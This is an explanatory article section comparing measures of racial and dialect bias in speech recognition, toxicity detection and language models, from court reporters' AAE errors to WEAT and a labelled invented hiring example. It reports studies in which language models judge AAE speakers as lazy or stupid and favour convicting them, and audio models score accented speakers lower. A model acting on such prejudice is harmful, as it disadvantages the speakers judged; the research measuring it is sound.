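In practice, the alternative to a recognizer is often a person, and people also make many errors on AAE. In *Testifying While Black*, Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) tested 27 court reporters in Philadelphia, whose transcripts become the official record of a trial. These reporters made up a third of the city's official court reporters, according to a summary by the lead researcher (Language Jones, *Testifying While Black*).

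| Result on recorded AAE | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Words transcribed correctly | 82.9 |
| Sentences transcribed correctly | 59.5 |
| Transcriptions that changed who, what, when or where | 31 |
| Failed attempts to paraphrase what the speaker meant | 77 |

All the reporters were certified as at least 95% accurate, but certification does not test accuracy on nonstandard dialects. Language Magazine reports that 11% of the transcriptions made no sense.

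The errors were probably concentrated in certain sentences. If each word had an independent 82.9% chance of being right, only about 27% of seven-word sentences would be entirely correct (0.829⁷), far below the actual 59.5%. The paraphrasing results are a reason for caution about human ratings, since someone who misunderstands a sentence cannot judge whether a transcript preserves its meaning.

The experiment does not show how often such errors change a verdict. The 95% standard is also an imperfect comparison, because the reporters met it on different material. In court, a reporter or lawyer can also ask a witness to repeat something, although this has its own drawbacks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) recounts how attorneys pressed Rachel Jeantel, who testified in AAE at George Zimmerman's trial for the killing of Trayvon Martin, to repeat her statements while observers mocked her speech.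 The researchers want certification to include a test on AAE, and they oppose using translators.

Other human transcripts are imperfect too. In the home-care study by Zolnoori and colleagues, commercial transcription services had a WER of 14% when measured against transcripts by specially trained assistants, partly because the services left out fillers and repetitions. The services were still clearly more accurate than the best recognizer, which had a median WER of 39%, but Zolnoori and colleagues did not report the services' errors by race.

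Current recognizers might do better or worse than court reporters on AAE. Courts could compare the two directly if researchers ran the Philadelphia recordings through current recognizers and had AAE speakers mark changes of meaning in both sets of transcripts.

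## Comparing word error rate gaps with other measures of bias in language technology

Racial bias in language technology takes many forms besides transcription errors. Moderation software may flag harmless posts by Black users more often than those by white users, and a chatbot may judge people by their dialect. People often cite WER gaps alongside figures on these other problems, although the figures measure different things.

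| What the measure observes | Examples | Closest type of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal performance | WER gaps, unequal false positive rates | Quality-of-service |
| Unequal treatment of equivalent input | The same statement in two dialects, the same script in two accents | Allocative |
| Associations inside a model | Word-embedding tests, stereotype benchmarks | Representational |

Allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly distributes or withholds resources, opportunities or information, for example when hiring software rejects qualified applicants. Representational harm lowers a group's standing in society, for example by stereotyping or demeaning its members. One type of harm can lead to another. A wrong word in a caption briefly confuses a viewer, but in the transcript of a recorded job interview it could lead an employer to reject the applicant.

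Researchers do not all draw these lines in the same place. Lin and colleagues, whose May 2026 survey covers over 400 studies of speech technology, count service gaps as a type of allocative harm. They list the misrecognition of habitual "be" under representational harm, because people who act on a faulty transcript may blame the speaker. They also sort fairness metrics into six families:

- group performance disparity, such as a WER gap;
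- statistical parity, which compares how often each group gets a certain outcome, either overall or among people with the same correct answer;
- calibration and threshold fairness, which tests whether one cutoff works equally well for all groups, for example in voice login;
- representational disentanglement, which measures how much a model's internal vectors reveal about a speaker's group;
- counterfactual fairness, which tests whether the output stays the same when only the speaker's apparent group changes;
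- stereotyping in generation, which examines what a system's text or speech conveys about different groups.

Most of these fit the table above, but overall statistical parity does not, because it doesn't depend on whether the outcomes are correct. For example, voice login software that accepted every caller, including impostors, would satisfy it.

### False positives in toxicity detection

Toxicity classifiers label posts as hateful or offensive so that platforms can hide them. A false positive is a harmless post that gets such a label, and

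false positive rate = non-offensive posts labeled offensive / all non-offensive posts

Sap, Card and colleagues compared this rate across dialects in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019). They trained one classifier on about 25,000 crowd-labeled tweets and another on about 100,000. They identified AAE with a model that estimates a tweet's dialect from its words.

| Result on test tweets (%) | AAE | White-aligned English |
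|---|---|---|
| False positives for "offensive", smaller collection | 46.3 | 9.0 |
| False positives for "abusive", larger collection | 26.0 | 4.5 |
| Overall accuracy, smaller collection | 94.3 | 87.5 |
| Overall accuracy, larger collection | 81.4 | 82.7 |

On the smaller collection, the classifier mislabeled 46.3% of the non-offensive AAE tweets, yet its overall accuracy was higher for AAE than for white-aligned English. This is possible because few of the AAE tweets counted as non-offensive. The classifier got only 5.7% of all AAE tweets wrong, so at most about 12% of them (5.7/46.3) can have been non-offensive. The crowd workers had labeled nearly all the rest "offensive", so a classifier that usually gives AAE that label will usually agree with them.

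Those labels were themselves doubtful. Sap and colleagues asked new workers whether tweets could offend anyone. The workers said yes for 42.5% of the AAE tweets when given no further information. The figure fell to 33.1% when the instructions pointed out the dialect, and to 30.1% when they pointed out the author's likely race. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, the experiment shows that the "correct" answers depended partly on what the workers knew about the dialect, much as reference transcripts depend on the transcriber.

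These classifiers are old, but newer ones can also react to words unrelated to abuse. Lin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bell and colleagues in which toxicity classifiers for speech flagged utterances more often when they mentioned demographic groups than when they were neutral.

### The same meaning in another dialect

To calculate a false positive rate, someone has to decide which posts are harmless. Researchers can avoid that decision by giving a model two versions of a text with the same meaning and checking whether its response changes.

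Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted this idea from linguistics experiments in which listeners judge speakers by their recordings. They put a tweet into a prompt such as 'A person who says "…" tends to be' and recorded the probability that a language model gave to words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". For n pairs of tweets, the association of a word x with AAE is

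score(x) = [log(p₁(x | AAE) / p₁(x | mainstream)) + … + log(pₙ(x | AAE) / pₙ(x | mainstream))] / n

If "lazy" had a probability of 2% after the AAE version of every tweet and 1% after the mainstream version, its score would be log 2, or about 0.69. A score of zero means the dialect makes no difference on average.

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models associated African American English (AAE) with words such as "dirty", "lazy" and "stupid", and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for AAE and 62.1% for mainstream English. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for AAE and 22.8% for mainstream English.

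The trial figures combine two sets of tweets, so they do not isolate the effect of dialect. One set pairs 2,019 AAE tweets with mainstream translations. The other has unrelated tweets in each dialect, so their topics can also differ. Hofmann and colleagues report consistent results for both sets, but a comparison with another dialect swap should use only the translated tweets.

Newer work tries to separate bias based on race from bias based on prestige. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University won a best paper award for one such study at an October 2026 conference on AI and society. They told Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that they gave ten open-weight models the same sentences in Standard American English, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, and had the models judge each speaker as a possible tenant, neighbor or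 roommate. A model that reacted only to prestige should favor Nigerian Standard English over Nigerian Pidgin, while one that reacted only to race should treat them alike.

Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports that AI models associated different dialects with different stereotypes, based on more than half a million scored judgments. The judgments come from 260 groups of sentences, with about 1,900 judgments per group. Judgments from the same group are no more independent than snippets from one speaker, so 260 is the more relevant sample size for a claim about the dialects in general.

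Abdullah says that this bias appears in the probabilities a model assigns to words and not in the final text, so ordinary tests of the model's output miss it. Whether the bias harms anyone therefore depends on how other software uses the model. Software that converts the probabilities into a score for each applicant would pass the bias on directly. If the software uses only the model's final yes or no, a small shift in probability changes the result only for borderline applicants.

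Dialect can also affect the quality of a chatbot's answers. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions in nonstandard dialects and found that accuracy fell by up to 20%. The size of the drop depended heavily on which grammatical feature was changed. Like a WER gap, this drop measures how well the product works by checking its output against correct answers. The test also holds the meaning constant, which is impossible when comparing interviews with different people.

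In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, Wu, Emami and colleagues (2026) tested six language models with 14 to 70 billion parameters and found a systematic preference for standard English. A speech recognizer that uses such a model as its decoder could have the same preference, although the short voice commands in Ginjala and colleagues' benchmark would rarely have revealed it.

### The same words in another voice

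Some models now judge or answer audio without producing a transcript, so WER cannot be measured. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports a University of Washington study in which models from Google and OpenAI scored speakers in interviews and tests. The models gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers, although everyone read the same script.

If the models had recognized every word and scored only the words, everyone would have got the same score apart from random variation. The difference must come from words the models got wrong or from the sound itself, which includes accent, reading speed, pauses and recording quality. Whether the difference is unfair also depends on the task. A test of spoken English may reasonably score pronunciation, but a job interview usually should not. The study compared national accents, so its result does not show how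 these models score Black Americans.

Researchers can hold more of the sound constant by converting a recording into another voice or accent. Lin and colleagues warn that no current method changes only a speaker's apparent group. Voice conversion also leaves traces in the audio that may affect a model's output.

*VIBE* (2026) uses real recordings instead. It measures how far a model's responses to one accent differ from its responses to others, with higher scores for larger differences. On recordings of 24 speakers, the average score was 8.25 when the models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed candidates, so testing only candidate reviews would miss most of the difference.

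Differences can also appear in one quality of an answer but not in another. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared chatbots' answers to speakers with six accents. On a five-point helpfulness scale, one model's answers to Southern British speakers scored highest and its answers to Eastern European speakers scored lowest, a gap of 0.59 points. In direct comparisons, answers to Eastern European speakers won only 31.6% of the time. But 88% of the comparisons for respectfulness ended in a tie, so a test of respectfulness alone would have found almost no difference, even though Eastern European speakers were getting less helpful answers.

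*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) found nine audio models fairly robust to demographic factors, but its demographic factor was gender, and it treated accent as a linguistic factor. So although the finding seems to contradict these results, it is not evidence that accent makes no difference.

### Associations between words

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017, requires no speakers, users or decisions. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. WEAT asks whether the names of one group are closer to pleasant words than the names of another group are. For a name w, a set of n pleasant words A and a set of n unpleasant words B,

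s(w) = (average cosine similarity of w to A) − (average cosine similarity of w to B)

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The size of the effect is then

d = (average s for European American names − average s for African American names) / standard deviation of s across all names

With groups of equal size, d cannot exceed 2. Caliskan and colleagues found a value of 1.41 for these names.

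A model can have a large d without associating African American names with unpleasant words. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) found that both groups of names were closer to positive than to negative emotion words, but European American names more so. The size of d also does not show how strong the associations are. If s averages 0.10 for one group and 0.04 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.04, d is 1.5. If all three numbers were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.5.

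WEAT also has statistical problems. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that it systematically overestimates bias. According to *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024), the test can confirm that a particular stereotype exists but cannot show that a model has no stereotypes, because it covers only the words on its lists.

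Current language models represent the same word differently in different sentences, so WEAT's single vector per word does not describe them well. Hofmann and colleagues' method, which partly replaces WEAT, also measures associations, but it uses whole sentences and does not name any group.

### Why the numbers cannot be ranked

Suppose someone wants to know whether speech recognition is more biased than toxicity detection or a language model acting as a judge. The obvious approach is to compare ratios. But each result has two, one for the bad outcome and one for the good outcome. In the 2020 audit by Koenecke and colleagues, the ratio of Black to white speakers' average WERs was

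0.35 / 0.19 = 1.84

If 1 minus WER counts as accuracy, the ratio of successes is

(1 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.19) = 0.65 / 0.81 = 0.80

The same transcripts can be described as having "84% more errors" or "20% less accuracy". The first sounds much worse, so it is easy to choose whichever figure suits an argument. US guidelines from 1978 on hiring tests treated a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it was below four fifths of the rate for the group selected most often. The accuracy ratio of 0.80 would just pass that test, although the error ratio is 1.84. The guidelines cover the selection of people, so they set no standard for speech recognition.

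The same calculation for the other studies gives these results. The bad outcome is a wrong word, a false positive, a conviction or a death sentence, depending on the study.

| Result | AAE or Black speakers (%) | Comparison group (%) | Difference (points) | Bad-outcome ratio | Good-outcome ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WER, 2020 audit | 35 | 19 | 16 | 1.84 | 0.80 |
| False positives for "offensive" | 46.3 | 9.0 | 37.3 | 5.1 | 0.59 |
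| Hypothetical convictions | 68.7 | 62.1 | 6.6 | 1.11 | 0.83 |
| Hypothetical death sentences | 27.7 | 22.8 | 4.9 | 1.21 | 0.94 |

The WER gap is far larger than the gap in convictions when measured by the ratio of bad outcomes, but the two are almost the same when measured by the ratio of good outcomes. The choice of ratio even changes which of the two results from Hofmann and colleagues has the larger gap. It is death sentences by the bad-outcome ratio, but convictions by the good-outcome ratio.

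Odds ratios solve this problem. The odds of a bad outcome are its rate divided by 1 minus its rate, and switching from bad to good outcomes only inverts the ratio. The odds ratio is 2.3 for WER, 8.7 for false positives, 1.34 for convictions and 1.30 for death sentences. But odds are meaningless for a WER above 1, and treating good and bad outcomes consistently still does not make the results comparable.

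Word error rate (WER) gaps are hard to compare with other measures of bias partly because their units differ. WER counts wrong words, a false positive rate counts harmless posts that a classifier flags, and WEAT's d is expressed in standard deviations. Wrong words can't be weighed against flagged posts unless someone decides how much each matters. Even "20% less accuracy" is ambiguous, since it could mean a fall from 80% to 60% or to 64%.

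High base rates also limit how large a ratio can be, as they do with WER. Even if the models had convicted every AAE speaker, the ratio would have been only 1.61, while the 9.0% false positive rate for white-aligned English allows a ratio of up to 11.

The measures also differ in whether they need a correct answer. WER depends on human transcripts and false positive rates depend on human labels, and both transcripts and labels can be biased. A dialect swap needs no correct answer, but someone has to check that the two versions mean the same thing. If a translation turns habitual "be" into a single event, the model's responses can legitimately differ.

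How the groups are defined can change a result as much as the choice of technology. When Sap and colleagues ran their first classifier on another 56 million tweets, the average probability of being offensive that it assigned was 38.7% for AAE tweets and 18.5% for white-aligned tweets, a ratio of 2.1. On tweets by people who had reported their own race, the figures were 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors, a ratio of 1.5. Many Black authors write mainstream English much of the time, so a gap by race will often be smaller than a gap by dialect. The 2020 speech audit compared people, most of whom spoke AAE to some degree, so it falls between a comparison by race and one by dialect.

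Finally, the measures use different kinds of samples. The 2020 audit sampled 115 speakers from five places. Hofmann and colleagues sampled tweets, and every AAE speaker in their trials was hypothetical. WEAT samples names, and when *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* repeated the names test on text from Twitter, some of the African American names did not occur there. A narrow confidence interval for one of these samples therefore cannot be used to judge the uncertainty in another.

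### How to make a fair comparison

Two measures become comparable when they describe the same people and the same decision. For hiring software, a comparison could follow these steps:

1. Choose one outcome that matters to the people affected, such as an invitation to a second interview.
2. Use the same applicants, or the same answers, for every test.
3. Define the groups before testing and use one definition throughout. If possible, record self-reported race and dialect separately and report both.
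4. Change one part of the system at a time, and count how many invitations change.
5. Report each group's invitation rate, the difference in percentage points, and the ratios of both invitations and rejections.
6. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling applicants and keeping all results for the same applicant together.

The fourth step converts the measures to a common unit, the number of invitations lost, so that the effects of transcription errors and biased scoring can be added or ranked. This is not possible with the original measures, such as a WER gap of ten points and a difference in average scores.

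### An invented example of a job interview

All figures in this example are invented. A company records interviews with 100 Black and 100 white applicants. A recognizer transcribes the answers, a language model scores the transcripts from 0 to 100, and everyone with at least 70 points gets a second interview. The WER is 15% for the Black applicants and 5% for the white applicants.

One applicant, asked about punctuality, answers, "I be in my office by 7:30". The recognizer writes "I'll be" instead of "I be", and the scoring model gives fewer points because the transcript no longer describes a habit, which is called transcription loss. The recognizer transcribes another applicant's "I be" correctly, but the model deducts points because it treats the grammar as a mistake, which is called scoring bias.

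To separate the two, the company scores three versions of each interview: the recognizer's transcript, an accurate human transcript in the applicant's own words, and a version of the human transcript that people who know AAE have rewritten in mainstream English without changing its meaning.

| Text that the model scores | Black applicants invited | White applicants invited | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
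| Human transcript, rewritten in mainstream English | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Human transcript, as spoken | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Recognizer's transcript | 44 | 65 | 21 |

With the rewritten transcripts, the groups do equally well, so the content of the answers does not explain the gap. Leaving the dialect in creates a gap of 10 invitations, which is the scoring bias. The recognizer's errors add another 11:

total gap = content + scoring bias + transcription loss = 0 + 10 + 11 = 21

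A perfect recognizer would therefore remove only about half of the gap. Neither the WERs of 15% and 5% nor a dialect swap on written text could have shown this.

Using the same applicants three times also makes the result more precise. With 100 people per group, the difference between 60 and 70 invitations has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points, so the scoring bias could be due to chance. But if exactly 10 Black applicants lost their invitation because of the dialect and nobody else's result changed, the margin for that change is only about 6 points.

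The order of the steps affects the split. If a recognizer transcribes "he a pastor" as "he's a pastor", the error can raise the applicant's score by hiding the dialect from a biased scoring model. In such cases, a more accurate recognizer would reduce invitations for Black applicants until the company also fixed the scoring. The company could check for this by also testing a corrected scoring model on the recognizer's transcripts.

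Studies give some support to each part of the example, though mostly for other groups. Lin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hickman and colleagues in which commercial recognizers transcribed second-language speakers less accurately in automatically scored job interviews. Having a person score the interviews instead might not solve the problem, since *Lost in Transcription* (2026) found that errors in subtitles lower people's ratings of both the speaker and the content.

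Equal invitation rates would not prove that the interview score is valid either. Lin and colleagues point out that some models of "hirability" reward speech with few pauses, although fluency may have little to do with the job. A company could remove every racial gap from such a score and still reject good applicants who stutter.

### Whether different measures agree

*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant et al., 2021) compared tests of word embeddings, such as WEAT, with bias in tasks such as hate speech detection across hundreds of trained models. It found no reliable correlation that held across tasks and languages. This suggests that the measures do not reflect one underlying level of bias, and that a quicker test of the embeddings cannot stand in for a test of the task. The paper recommended measuring bias in the task itself.

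One objection is that the two kinds of test often covered different biases. An embedding test might check whether female names are close to words about family, while the task test checks whether a classifier flags tweets about women. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) therefore took the words for the embedding test from the task's own data. Correlations were moderate to high for some tasks but weak or absent for others. Mismatched tests explain part of the earlier disagreement, but even a matched embedding test can't safely replace testing the task.

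A correlation can also have a trivial cause. *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* (2022) found that WEAT scores for text from different regions correlated with measures of racial hostility in those regions, but that the frequency of Black names relative to white names in the text explained all of these correlations.

Measures of bias disagree more clearly for large language models. When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, its strongest associations were all positive, including "brilliant" and "intelligent". Its strongest associations with AAE speakers were all negative. Training with human feedback seems to widen this difference. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favorability of associations with African Americans, when the models were asked directly, was −0.22 for GPT-3, which was trained without human feedback, and 1.05 for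 GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. The average for associations with AAE hardly changed (−1.15 and −1.03).

Their most relevant finding for speech recognition is that larger models predicted AAE text better but showed stronger prejudice against its speakers. Prejudice can therefore worsen as performance improves, so a falling WER for Black speakers is no evidence that a voice assistant judges them more fairly. These models are several generations old and current ones may differ, but the Dalhousie results suggest that the prejudice has not disappeared.

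Even the same statistic can rank recognizers differently when speakers are grouped by accent instead of ethnicity. Ginjala and colleagues calculated the max/min ratio of WERs for both groupings. Across their eight models other than wav2vec 2.0, the rank correlation between the two ratios is −0.36. With so few models, this could easily be chance, but it gives no reason to expect that a recognizer with a small accent gap will also have a small ethnic gap. The larger Granite model had the lowest ratio for ethnicity (2.28) and the second highest for accent (3.74).

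Results agree much more closely when researchers keep the measure and the type of group the same. When *VIBE* repeated its accent test on a second set of recordings, with different speakers and sentences, it ranked the models similarly (a rank correlation of 0.76). It did not compare the absolute scores, because the two sets covered different accents. A bias measure can thus give fairly consistent results, but only for the kind of bias it tests.

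### A single combined score

A single bias score covering recognition errors, unequal treatment and stereotypes would be convenient for companies and regulators. A buyer can choose only one system, so choosing between one with a low WER gap and one with little scoring bias already means judging which matters more. A published formula at least makes that judgment visible and lets others dispute the weights. It also makes it harder for a company to advertise only the measure on which its product does best.

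A score that combines the WER gap with other measures of bias can hide a serious problem. If a voice assistant has almost no WER gap but gives worse medical advice to some speakers, an average of the two measures may look acceptable. The measures also lack a common unit. One could rescale each relative to other systems, but then a product's score would change whenever someone added a competitor to the ranking, even if the product stayed the same.

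Some fairness criteria are also mathematically incompatible, as Lin and colleagues explain. Suppose 40% of the applicants in one group and 20% in another are qualified, and a system accepts 90% of qualified and 10% of unqualified applicants in both. Its error rates are the same for both groups, but it accepts 42% of the first group (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) and 26% of the second (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1). To equalize the acceptance rates, it would have to treat equally qualified people differently. If a single score rewarded both kinds of equality, every useful system in this situation would lose points, and the score's weights would determine which kind of equality was sacrificed.

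A combined figure makes sense for a single decision, as in the interview example, where transcription loss and scoring bias both keep some applicants from being invited. Separate results are more useful across different products and harms. A hiring company needs to know how many qualified people it turns away, while someone who relies on captions needs to know how many words will be wrong.
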